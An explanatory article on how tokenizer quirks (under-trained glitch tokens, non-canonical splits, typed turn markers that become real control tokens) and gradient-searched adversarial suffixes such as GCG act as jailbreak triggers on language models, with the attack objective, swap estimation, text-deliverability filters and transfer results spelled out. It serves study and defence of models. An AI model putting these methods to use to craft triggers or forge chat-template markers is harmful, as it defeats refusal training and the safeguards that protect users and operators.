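# Tokenizer quirks as attack triggers on language models, and their relation to adversarial suffixes

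## How text becomes tokens

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The network works on numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into short units called tokens, most of which are common words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with a number, called its token ID. The tokenizer also converts the IDs that the model produces back into text.

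Developers usually build the tokenizer before the model, often from different data, and the two do not match perfectly. Some strings reach the model as tokens that rarely occurred in its training data, some as an unfamiliar sequence of tokens, and some as the markers that separate turns in a conversation. An attacker can try to use such a string as a trigger, an input that changes the model's output in a way the developer did not intend. Adversarial suffixes are a better-known kind of trigger and are found by automated search. A program tries many token sequences at the end of a request and keeps the ones that push the model towards the response the attacker wants. Both kinds of trigger act on the token sequence, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how text becomes tokens.

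### From bytes to a vocabulary

A computer stores text as bytes, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The usual encoding, UTF-8, uses one to four bytes per character. The letter t is the single byte 116, é takes two bytes (195 and 169), and most emoji take four. A tokenizer that starts from bytes can therefore encode text in any script, but some of its tokens may hold only part of a character.

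A few models work on bytes directly. But byte sequences are long, so these models can handle only shorter texts for the same amount of computation, and in practice they perform worse (Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran, 2024, *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs*).

The usual compromise is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens that a tokenizer and its model share. In the procedure described in *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the developer first splits a body of text into bytes. The developer then finds the most frequent adjacent pair, joins that pair throughout the text, and adds it to the vocabulary as a new token. This merging repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. The tokenizer keeps the merges, in order, as a list of rules.

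Suppose a toy corpus consists of the word "hen" six times, "then" four times and "ten" three times. The vocabulary starts as the letters e, h, n and t.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | Corpus afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | h e n (6), t h e n (4), t e n (3) |
| 1 | e + n | 13 | h en (6), t h en (4), t en (3) |
| 2 | h + en | 10 | hen (6), t hen (4), t en (3) |
| 3 | t + hen | 4 | hen (6), then (4), t en (3) |
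| 4 | t + en | 3 | hen (6), then (4), ten (3) |

The vocabulary now has eight entries. They can take the IDs 0 to 7 in this order: e, h, n, t, en, hen, then, ten.

The token "en" was a necessary step towards the three longer tokens. After the fourth merge, no word in the corpus contains it as a separate token, but it stays on the list. A model trained on this corpus would never receive its ID, 4, or the IDs of the four single letters. Real vocabularies have such leftovers too, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) counts them among the sources of under-trained tokens, which are entries that rarely or never occurred during training. Those vocabularies are much bigger, with 32,000 entries in Llama 2, 50,257 in GPT-2 and 256,000 in Gemma, Google's family of open models.

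### Encoding, decoding and embedding

To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merge rules in order. For "tenth" it starts with t e n t h. The first rule joins e and n, giving t en t h. The second and third rules don't apply. The fourth joins t and en, giving ten t h, or token IDs 7, 3, 1. No more rules apply, so the tokenizer stops.

A BPE tokenizer chooses which merge rule to apply by the rule's rank, regardless of where in the text it applies. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) defines this precisely and compares two widespread implementations, SentencePiece and HuggingFace's. They loop through the rules slightly differently but give identical tokens whenever each rule joins pieces that earlier rules made, which is true of any list of rules learned from a corpus. A given text therefore always yields the same token sequence.

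BPE is not designed to find the longest token that fits or the shortest sequence of tokens, so its output can be surprising. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes several examples, such as GPT-2's tokenizer cutting "Thing" into T + hing even though its vocabulary contains both "Th" and "ing". Tokenizers also commonly cut the text at spaces before they merge anything, and keep each space with the word that follows it, so the same word can be one token at the start of a line and a different token in mid-sentence.

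Decoding is much simpler. The tokenizer looks up the string for each ID and joins the strings. For example, the IDs 7, 3 and 1 stand for "ten", "t" and "h", which join to form "tenth".

For every vocabulary entry, the model stores an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors form the rows of a matrix, and a token's ID is its row number. To process "tenth", the model first fetches rows 7, 3 and 1. It works from these vectors and has no direct access to the letters. The IDs don't encode spelling either, so the model has to learn any resemblance between "hen" (5) and "then" (6) in training. Training changes a token's input vector mainly when that token occurs in the text. If a token never occurs, its row stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero, depending on the training set-up.

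At the other end stands a matrix of output embeddings (some models use a single matrix for both jobs). The model multiplies the vector it has computed for the current position with every row of this matrix, gets one score per token, and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score of j) over all tokens j

A model gives every token a nonzero probability, so it can emit any sequence of token IDs, including sequences its tokenizer would never produce.

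### One text, many token sequences

Most words can be split into tokens in several ways, because the vocabulary keeps the short pieces alongside the long ones. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, give the example of "penguin". Llama 3's tokenizer splits it into p + enguin, but peng and uin are also in the vocabulary, and peng + uin decodes to the same word.

The canonical tokenization of a text is the sequence the tokenizer produces for it. Any other sequence that decodes to the same text is non-canonical. In the toy vocabulary, "then" has one canonical tokenization, ID 6, and three non-canonical ones: t + hen, t + h + en, and the four single letters. In real vocabularies, the number of tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 tokenizations of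 "Tokens" under Llama 2's vocabulary, and more than 10^267 for the paper's abstract.

As Vieira and colleagues explain, a sequence of token IDs is canonical exactly when it is unchanged by a round trip, in which the sequence is decoded to text and the text is encoded again. In GPT-2, "th" has the ID 400 and "e" has the ID 68. The sequence 400, 68 decodes to "the", but "the" encodes as the single ID 1169, so the sequence is not canonical. Encoding a text and then decoding the result, by contrast, always returns the original text if the tokenizer loses no characters.

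The round trip can also test individual tokens. Land and Bartolo decode each token by itself, encode the string again, and label the token unreachable if this gives a different ID. Most unreachable tokens come from configuration errors or conflicts between learned and manually added tokens. In Cohere's Command R models, they found over 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that no text could produce.

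Token IDs seem to change only rarely when a model's output is decoded to text and re-encoded. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) tested this on 2,048 completions from each of four models in each of three settings. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had the highest failure rate, with different IDs for 106 completions (5.2%) on school mathematics problems in a chat format. The other three models never exceeded 0.39%. Counted by token, the mismatch never exceeded 0.08%. In 201 of the 274 stretches that differed, the encoder had joined tokens that the model had emitted separately.

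Models sometimes assign a higher probability to a non-canonical split than to the canonical one. In a 2024 study by Geh and colleagues, the Gemma model gave the word "tongueless", with a space before it, a probability of 0.518 for the natural split tongue + less and 0.474 for the canonical split. For short, common strings, though, the canonical split usually gets nearly all of the probability.

Although the numbers are small, they have already led to changes in software. When a developer trains a model on its own output and stores that output as text, the training software may re-encode it into tokens that the model never chose. vLLM is a widely used program for running models. Its October 2025 post, *No More Retokenization Drift*, describes this problem and announces an option to return the exact token IDs along with the text.

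### Where tokenizer and model can disagree

The mismatches that matter for triggers come from the data used to build the tokenizer, the token splits that occur in training, and the strings developers reserve to mark structure.

Fitting the tokenizer and model together would be ideal, but it is hard to do efficiently. Rajaraman and colleagues explain that developers normally fit the tokenizer on part of the data and freeze it before training the model. Other developers reuse a tokenizer from an older model and then train on quite different text. A string that was frequent enough in the tokenizer's data to get its own token may be almost absent from the model's data. The token's vector then stays close to its initial value. Some of these tokens are glitch tokens, which make a model fail at tasks as simple as repeating them.

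An unfamiliar split can consist entirely of familiar tokens. Training text passes through the tokenizer, so each passage arrives in its canonical form. Vieira and colleagues conclude that a non-canonical sequence cannot occur in such a corpus, however large it is. That holds for the standard procedure, but some developers train with BPE-dropout, which skips merge rules at random so that the training data includes several splits of the same word. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output also introduces a few non-canonical sequences, as long as the trainer keeps the original token IDs. Zheng and colleagues found that models with instruction training process non-canonical input fairly well, even though it is unfamiliar.

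A vocabulary also contains control tokens, which represent structure (the start of a turn, a speaker's role, the result of a tool) rather than ordinary prose. Each has a written form, called a reserved string, so that programs and people can refer to it, but anyone can type that string. Software has to interpret the string as either the control token or ordinary characters, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

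A chat template uses control tokens to arrange a conversation between several speakers into the single sequence of IDs that the model receives. The sequence typically begins with a marker and the role "system", followed by the developer's instructions and a marker that ends the turn. The user's message comes next, wrapped in the same way. The marker that opens the assistant's turn comes last, and the model continues from there until it emits an end marker. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) counts four control tokens in the template of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, eight in that of Qwen3.8-27B and thirteen in that of gemma-4-31B-it. It describes a template as a mix of trusted text, which the developer wrote, and message content, which may come from anyone. If one encoder handles both, a marker that a user types can turn into the real control token.

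A control token can also become ordinary tokens by mistake. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports a case with Harmony, the chat format of OpenAI's open-weight models. The model put a control token in the wrong place, and its written form leaked into the decoded text. When the server rebuilt the prompt from text at the next turn, the string was encoded as ordinary tokens and the structural marker was lost.

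Refusal training comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model requests paired with good responses, which for harmful requests are refusals. The training raises the probability of these responses, and by convention only the response tokens count towards the loss, the error that training reduces. In preference training, people or other models compare several responses to a request, and developers adjust the weights to favour the better one. The result is a tendency in the model's own predictions, not a separate filter that inspects text. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh and colleagues describe this result as a shift of probability from harmful responses to harmless ones, and argue that the shift centres on the canonical tokenization of the request. This began as an intuition about how training works,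 but their experiments partly support it, since models sometimes answered a request in another tokenization after refusing it in the canonical one.

### What "universal" means, and what an attacker can reach

Writers on triggers use the word "universal" in two senses. A trigger is universal across inputs if the same fixed token sequence shifts the output when an attacker adds it to many different requests. A trigger is universal across models if a sequence built for one model also works on others, which is more clearly called transfer. These properties are independent, so a sequence may work on every request to one model and on no other model.

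Token IDs have no meaning outside their own vocabulary. ID 1169 is "the" in GPT-2's vocabulary but an unrelated token in others. Between models with different tokenizers, a trigger has to be transferred as text, which the second tokenizer may split differently. Even a shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee that a trigger will work in both models. Land and Bartolo list one token that they confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although all three use the same tokenizer.

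A quirk's usefulness as a trigger also depends on the attacker's access. A text-only attacker, who types into a chat window or places a document where the model will retrieve it, has the least access. Yang and colleagues assume this attacker in their work on forged turn markers. Everything the attacker writes goes through the tokenizer, so the model receives a canonical sequence, and the attacker cannot use non-canonical splits or unreachable tokens. The attacker can still use an under-trained token if ordinary text produces it, or a control token if the software converts its written form. OpenAI's public API roughly illustrates what users with this access can see. It reports usage and the log-probabilities of tokens but not their IDs, according to Microsoft's documentation for Agent-lightning, a framework for training agents.

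A caller with token-ID access can bypass the encoder and give the model any sequence of tokens in its vocabulary, canonical or not. People who run their own model server commonly have this access, often for good reasons. *ProRL Agent* (2026), for instance, describes a training system that sends prompt IDs straight to the server to avoid the errors that come from converting tokens to text and back. The option that vLLM announced gives callers less power because it only reports the input and output IDs. No repair to the tokenizer can stop a caller who supplies the IDs, a limit that Yang and colleagues acknowledge for their own defence.

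An attacker with access to the model's weights, which are public for open-weight models, is in the strongest position. This attacker can search the embedding matrix for rows that training barely changed, which is how Land and Bartolo pick out their candidates. The attacker can also compute gradients, which measure how the probability of a chosen response would change if the vector at some position in the prompt moved slightly. A search program can use these gradients to choose which tokens to try next.

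An attacker may well have more access while building a trigger than while using it. A suffix from a gradient search on an open model starts as a list of token IDs, but the attacker must convert it to text to send it to a hosted service, whose tokenizer then splits the text again. If the original list was non-canonical, even the model the attacker built it for will receive different tokens.

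## Triggers found by search

A program that searches for a trigger needs a way to score each token sequence it tries. The usual score grew out of work on image recognition. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found single faint patterns that make a classifier likely to mislabel almost any natural image they are added to. A universal trigger is a fixed token sequence that has the same effect when added to text.

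### The objective

Write t for the trigger, x for an input and y for the output the attacker wants. The score of a trigger is

score(t) = average over inputs x of log p(y | x with t attached)

and the search looks for the sequence t, of a chosen length, with the highest score. If y is a label, such as "negative" for a film review, p is the probability that a classifier gives to that label. If y is a piece of text, log p is a sum with one term per token of y, because the model predicts the tokens one after another. Most papers flip the sign and speak of minimising a loss, the average of −log p. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020), which proposes a way to detect such triggers, writes the loss in this form for classifiers and sums only over inputs whose true label is not already the attacker's target.

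Averaging over inputs makes the trigger universal. A sequence that works on one input and fails on the rest gets a poor score, so the search favours sequences whose effect doesn't depend on the surrounding text.

Trying every sequence is impossible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, like Llama 2's, gives about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens. A search therefore starts from an arbitrary sequence and improves it one token at a time. This is still slow if the search runs the model on every possible replacement, which takes 32,000 runs per position for each input.

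### Estimating the effect of a swap

Gradients make the search affordable. Let e be the embedding of the token now at some position in the trigger, e' the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the average loss with respect to e. To a first approximation the loss changes in a straight line, so

loss(e') ≈ loss(e) + (e' − e) · g

where the dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The estimated change in loss is (e' − e) · g. Since e · g is the same for every candidate, the program can rank the whole vocabulary by e' · g alone. One forward and one backward pass per input give the gradients for all positions of the trigger. After that, each candidate costs a single dot product instead of a run of the model.

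An invented example shows how well this works. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, (u, v), and the trigger is the single token "the", with embedding (1, 1). The attacker wants it to work on two inputs. The loss is 1.7 + 0.2u² on the first input and 1.7 + 0.4(v − 2)² on the second. At (1, 1) the losses are 1.9 and 2.1, an average of 2.0. The gradients there are (0.4, 0) and (0, −0.8), so their average, g, is (0.2, −0.4).

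| Candidate | Embedding | Change from "the" | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 3) | (0, 2) | −0.8 | 0 |
| lamp | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| seven | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | +0.2 | +0.3 |

The estimate ranks "river" first, but "river" is no better than "the", because the loss on the second input falls until v reaches 2 and then climbs back to where it began. The useful swap is "lamp", which lowers the average loss to 1.7 and so raises the typical probability of the target from about 13.5% to 18.3%. The estimate can be wrong because a gradient gives only the slope at the current embedding, and the embeddings of other tokens may be far away. Practical searches therefore use the estimate only to make a shortlist, then run the model on each shortlisted token to find the true loss.

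### The first universal triggers for text

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, built the search that later work extends. They took the swap estimate from HotFlip, an earlier method that attacked one input at a time, and averaged the gradient over batches of inputs. The search starts with a filler such as "the the the", shortlists replacements for each position, and scores them by their actual loss. It also uses beam search, carrying several partly improved sequences forward at once, which helped little with classifiers but a lot with question answering.

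The first target was a sentiment classifier for film reviews. The search excluded words that express sentiment, since it would otherwise return words like "amazing". Putting three unrelated words in front of every review cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Accuracy fell to 46% with one word and to 13% with ten.

The second task used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the second sentence and report that accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 89.94% to 0.55%. The first figure is the mean of three models without a trigger, and the second matches their mean with the word "championship". The word "nobody" lowered accuracy further, to 0.03%, 0.15% and 0.50% on the three models.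 The search had used gradients from only two of the models, but accuracy fell just as far on the third.

"Nobody" is a common word that appeared many times in every model's training data, so the failure can't come from a rare token. In the SNLI training data, the word is strongly associated with the label "contradiction", and the models had learned that shortcut. Wallace and colleagues confirmed this without a search by taking the words most associated with contradiction straight from the data. One of them, "tv", lowered a model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.45%. The shortcut was less effective against contradiction pairs, where triggers lowered accuracy by only about 10 to 20 points. This kind of search exploits whatever lowers the loss, which here was a bias in the training data unrelated to the tokenizer.

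For the third task, the researchers used SQuAD, in which a model answers a question by selecting a span from a paragraph. They wrote the false answer they wanted into the trigger and searched for the tokens around it. They counted a success only if the model selected exactly that answer. The triggers succeeded on 31.6% of "why" questions and on 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. The paper's abstract gives 72% for "why" questions, which seems to refer to a shortened trigger on a different model, where the rate was 72.9%. Changing the false answer but keeping the other tokens often raised the success rate, so much of the trigger's effect came from the surrounding tokens.

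The SQuAD triggers also worked, though unevenly, on models they weren't built for. The "why" trigger succeeded on 49.7% of questions with one model, 20.6% with another that processes words as characters, and 14.2% with a third that has a different architecture. Triggers had therefore shown some transfer between models that split text differently four years before the attacks on chatbots.

The last target was GPT-2, which generates text freely. A six-token trigger made the smallest version produce explicitly racist statements in 63% of 100 samples. The same trigger did so in 58% of samples from a version three times as large. Unlike "nobody", this sequence was nonsense, and Wallace and colleagues offer no explanation for it.

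### Greedy coordinate gradient

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the search to chat models that, unlike GPT-2, had refusal training. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), became the standard way to find adversarial suffixes.

Zou and colleagues mainly changed the target y. An attacker can't write a model's full answer in advance, and a good answer to one request is useless for the next, so GCG targets only the opening of a compliant reply. For the harmless request "Explain how tides work", the target would be "Sure, here is how tides work". Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model that has begun to agree will probably continue. The target restates the request because, if it were just "Sure", the search could succeed with a suffix that changes the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

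With x for the whole prompt, suffix included, and y₁ to y_H for the tokens of the target, the loss is

L(x) = − [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})]

Zou and colleagues rank swaps in the way derived above, but use different notation. They represent a token as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, all zero except for a 1 at the token's own ID, and take the gradient with respect to that list. The embedding is the sum of all rows of the embedding matrix, each multiplied by its entry in the list, so the gradient for entry j is e_j · g, the same quantity as before.

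At each step, the program shortlists the 256 most promising replacements for each of the 20 suffix positions, which gives 5,120 possible swaps out of some 640,000. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It repeats this for 500 steps. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, differs mainly in that it chooses one position in advance at each step and tests replacements only there. This small difference had a large effect on how often the methods could make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, output an exact string. GCG succeeded in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%, with the same number of model runs per step.

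To make the suffix universal, the program adds up the losses and gradients over several requests. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. They then also added up losses and gradients over several models, hoping the suffix would transfer to others. Adding gradients across models requires a shared vocabulary, because each gradient has one entry per token and the entries have to line up. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) report in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* that a search without gradients can combine models with different tokenizers. They also report that its suffixes, each made for one request, transferred better than GCG's to closed models from 2023 and 2024.

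Mathematically, the trigger does not have to come last. Wallace and colleagues optimised their triggers for the front of the input, and their "why" trigger for SQuAD worked slightly better when they moved it to the end. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) treats the position of the searched tokens as another choice for the attacker, and so for anyone testing a model's robustness.

### What GCG achieved in 2023

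GCG worked very well on the models it was built for. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and then tried it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of these with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's chat model at the time.

The results on commercial models, whose weights the researchers didn't have, drew the most attention. The researchers built suffixes on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested them on 388 requests. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded.

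| Model | No suffix | Best single suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

People who cite the paper tend to quote figures like those in the last column, which count an attack as successful if at least one of four suffixes works. That is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker could do. The middle column is the right measure of whether one fixed sequence works everywhere, and its figures are much lower. Joining three suffixes into a single long one raised the rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 to 24.2%.

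Zou and colleagues give a reason for caution about the high rates on OpenAI's models. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image classifiers transfer much better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. They also found that transfer to the commercial models improved during the first half of a search and then declined, even though the loss on the open models stayed low, which suggests that the suffix was overfitting to the open models.

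### From token IDs back to text

GCG swaps token IDs, so it can end on a non-canonical sequence, which an attacker who can only send text can't deliver. In the toy vocabulary of the previous section, it might end on t + en, with IDs 3 and 4. The service's tokenizer would turn "ten" into the single ID 7, so the low loss the search measured would no longer apply.

The remedy is to keep only sequences that survive the round trip:

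encode(decode(t)) = t

According to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), GCG discards candidates whose token IDs change when they are decoded to text and tokenized again, unless every candidate in the batch fails this test. Checking only that the number of tokens stays the same would not be enough for a trigger. For example, Llama 3's tokenizer turns the pair peng + uin into p + enguin, which is also two tokens long but gives the model different input. The method in *Look It Up* (2026) for hiding a watermark in generated text checks only the number of tokens, which is enough there because each token carries one bit and only its position matters.

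Testing the suffix by itself is not enough, because the tokenizer can merge characters across the boundary between the request and the suffix. Suppose a request in the toy vocabulary ends in "t" and the suffix begins with "hen". Each passes the test alone, but together they spell "then", which is ID 6. This violates an assumption stated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), that tokenizing the request and suffix together gives the same result as tokenizing each separately and joining the lists. Merges can also occur where the suffix meets the text of the chat template.

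*AdversariaLLM* (2025) tested a filter that takes the boundaries into account on 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts. The filter caught 2% more unreachable sequences than existing filters, and the difference affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older filters were unreachable. An evaluation that feeds unreachable token IDs directly to a model overstates what a text-only attacker could do.

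A suffix that passes the filter is canonical, so on the model it was built for, its effect can't come from an unfamiliar split of familiar words. The filter doesn't guarantee this for a model with a different tokenizer.

### Do the triggers transfer?

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested on 13 open models whether triggers transfer from one model to another. They rebuilt three triggers with each of three model combinations that Zou and colleagues had used. For each target model, they measured by how many percentage points the trigger changed the share of requests that got a harmful answer. They scored the replies with a classifier given both the request and the reply, instead of the earlier method of matching strings in the reply.

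Some triggers transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted them. The average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one of the Starling models. These three had gone through preference training for safety, and Meade and colleagues found the same resistance in every such model they tested. Building triggers on such models was hard and didn't help with the others. Three triggers made for Llama2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points.

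Models with only supervised fine-tuning were much easier to break. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned several that refused nearly all harmful requests in ordinary tests, but GCG broke them within the first few steps. A model can evidently learn to refuse a plainly worded request without learning to keep refusing when odd tokens follow it.

In their experiments, triggers built on Llama2-7B-Chat failed on Llama2-13B-Chat, and vice versa, even though the two models use the same tokenizer and so received the same IDs. A shared tokenizer is therefore not enough for a trigger to transfer. It isn't necessary either, since the 2023 suffixes had some success on commercial models that represent the same text with quite different tokens.

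The paper's title overstates its findings. Meade and colleagues call their results "not contradictory" to the earlier ones, and they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable triggers, not that such triggers cannot exist. Their tests were also limited, since they used only 25 requests per trigger and stopped each search after 24 hours, when some had not yet found a working trigger. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) renamed the paper *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* for journal publication and wrote that triggers are "not consistently transferable".

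Their objection concerns transfer between models. The same experiments gave fairly good results for the other sense of "universal", in which one sequence works for many requests. On four models with supervised fine-tuning, triggers worked even better on 25 new requests from the same collection than on the 25 used in the search. They also worked on requests about quite different subjects, such as hate speech, though less well on one of the test sets. All these requests were of similar length, so the triggers might work less well on longer prompts.

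### Newer models and stricter scoring

GCG has mostly performed less well in later measurements than in those of 2023. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tests one suffix optimised on 25 requests and scores the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.286 on those requests and 0.281 on new ones, which is further evidence that a suffix that works on the requests used in the search works about equally well on others. On the original 25 requests, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct averaged only 0.049 and the 32B version 0.026. All three models had preference training, so that training alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is.

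The two Qwen models gave compliant answers on unrelated topics, such as Marvel characters or fitness tips, rather than simply refusing. The suffix produced the agreeable tone it was optimised for, but the answers were useless to the attacker. Zou and colleagues tried to prevent a similar failure by restating the request in the target.

Such replies also inflate measured success rates, because a scoring method that looks only at how a reply begins would count many of them as successes. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that this kind of scoring substantially overestimates how well the attack works, compared with a stricter method in which GPT-4o judged the meaning of the reply. Older success rates based on opening words or matched strings are therefore best read as upper limits. The study also found that success rates fall as models get larger,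 and that prompts about coding were more vulnerable than the usual safety prompts.

These results do not establish how vulnerable the leading models of 2026 are. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the closed models that Nurlanov and colleagues attacked are no newer. Plain GCG's declining success as model size increases gives some reason to expect it to do worse on larger models, but a trend among open models is weak evidence about commercial systems with different training and additional safeguards.

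### Triggers that read like language

Most triggers found by search are gibberish, so people can easily notice them and perplexity filters, which reject improbable text, can easily catch them. Several researchers have therefore changed the search objective to also reward natural wording. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) returned to film reviews and added two constraints to the search of Wallace and colleagues. Candidates had to fit a common pattern of word classes, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and a term in the loss penalised sequences to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. One resulting trigger was "wondrously radiant vitality". Triggers of this kind cut a classifier's accuracy on negative reviews from 89% to 12%.

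The phrase reads naturally, but it is also praise. Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words for this reason, while Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed them. In their own baseline, putting "bad bad bad" in front of positive reviews was enough to lower accuracy from 91% to 38%. Much of the effect may come from the classifier interpreting the added words correctly but giving them too much weight. A natural-sounding trigger is more convincing when its wording has no obvious connection to the output it causes.

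For chat models, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) also aims for semantically coherent attacks. Even plain GCG, which has no such constraint, sometimes produces partly readable suffixes. Zou and colleagues noticed that part of one suffix read like a clumsy instruction to begin the reply with the word the search was targeting. Other suffixes had much less discernible structure, although the researchers had the impression that combining several requests and models made readable fragments more likely.

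## Under-trained tokens and how they are detected

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) discovered the best-known glitch tokens by accident while working on another kind of search for prompts. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* describes their method, which uses gradients to adjust a model's input vectors until a chosen output becomes likely, while keeping the vectors close to the embeddings of real tokens. The method relies on tokens with related meanings having similar embeddings. They had seen this by applying k-means clustering, which sorts points into groups around shared centres, to the 50,257 tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share.

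To find out what each cluster was about, they looked up the token closest to its centre. They kept getting the same few strange strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (a leading space is part of the token). These tokens seldom belonged to the cluster whose centre they were closest to. They lay near the centre of the entire vocabulary, so they were fairly close to everything. In GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 from that centre, while the average token was 1.003 away.

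An internet search for the strings turned up little, so they asked ChatGPT about them, and it read " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". They then asked an instruction-following version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, which they gave to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and ChatGPT failed to repeat 374 of them. They called about 133 of these "truly weird", because the models stalled or answered with something unrelated or insulting. They called the other 241 "merely confused"; for example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website".

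Closeness to the centre is a poor test for such tokens. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins report that the strange tokens in GPT2-xl, a larger version of GPT-2, tend to lie as far from the centre as possible. Even in the smallest GPT-2, where many are close to it, the most distant tokens include "inventoryQuantity" and "natureconservancy", both from their collection of strange tokens. The models did have trouble repeating these tokens. After three examples of correct repetition, GPT2-small repeated 18 of 85 strange tokens, GPT-J 17 and GPT2-xl 43, whereas all three repeated between 82 and 100 of 100 ordinary English words. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokens' embeddings had hardly moved from their starting values, which differ between models.

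### How the strings got into the vocabulary

Rumbelow and Watkins proposed the first explanation, which was that OpenAI built the tokenizer's vocabulary from text scraped from the web and then trained the models on a more carefully selected collection. Many of the strings look like text a developer would remove from training data. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan are the names of Reddit users who were active in r/counting, a forum where people count upwards one post at a time. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "inventoryQuantity" come from the code behind web shops, and " srfN" appears in saved games of the space-flight simulator Kerbal Space Program.

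A string can enter a vocabulary even if it is common in only one place. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, describe this with a simple threshold model. A string t becomes a token if

count of t in dataset D + count of t everywhere else ≥ θ

where θ is a threshold that depends on the size of the vocabulary. Suppose θ is 1,000, and a username occurs 1,500 times on one forum and 40 times in the rest of the corpus. The forum alone is enough to make the name a token. If the developer then leaves the forum out of the model's training data, the model sees the name about 40 times, or never. Jain and colleagues use the model for a different purpose, to infer from a vocabulary which datasets its tokenizer was built on, and they acknowledge that it simplifies BPE, in which each merge changes the counts available to later ones.

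OpenAI's tokenizer data is not public, so the account of GPT-2's vocabulary is a plausible reconstruction. Land and Bartolo could check the same mechanism in StarCoder2, a family of open models for programming, because its tokenizer data is available. They traced several long under-trained tokens to a single document that repeats a string of pseudo-Latin to show how long Java variable names can be. A single file of solutions to a word game produced several tokens for Swiss German dialects. They suggest limiting how much any one document can add to a pair's count.

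BPE also leaves fragments of such strings in the vocabulary. GPT-2's merged tokens are numbered in the order they were added. "Nitrome" has the ID 42066, " TheNitrome" 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" 42090, so the last two come from consecutive merges. When the tokenizer processes the full username, it forms " TheNitrome" and then immediately joins it to "Fan". The model therefore receives " TheNitrome" as a token only if the text contains those letters without "Fan" after them, which is even rarer than the username. The token "en" went unused in the toy vocabulary for the same reason. Rumbelow and Watkins list 14 families of such tokens, one of which runs from "oreAnd" through "oreAndOnline" and "InstoreAndOnline" to "BuyableInstoreAndOnline".

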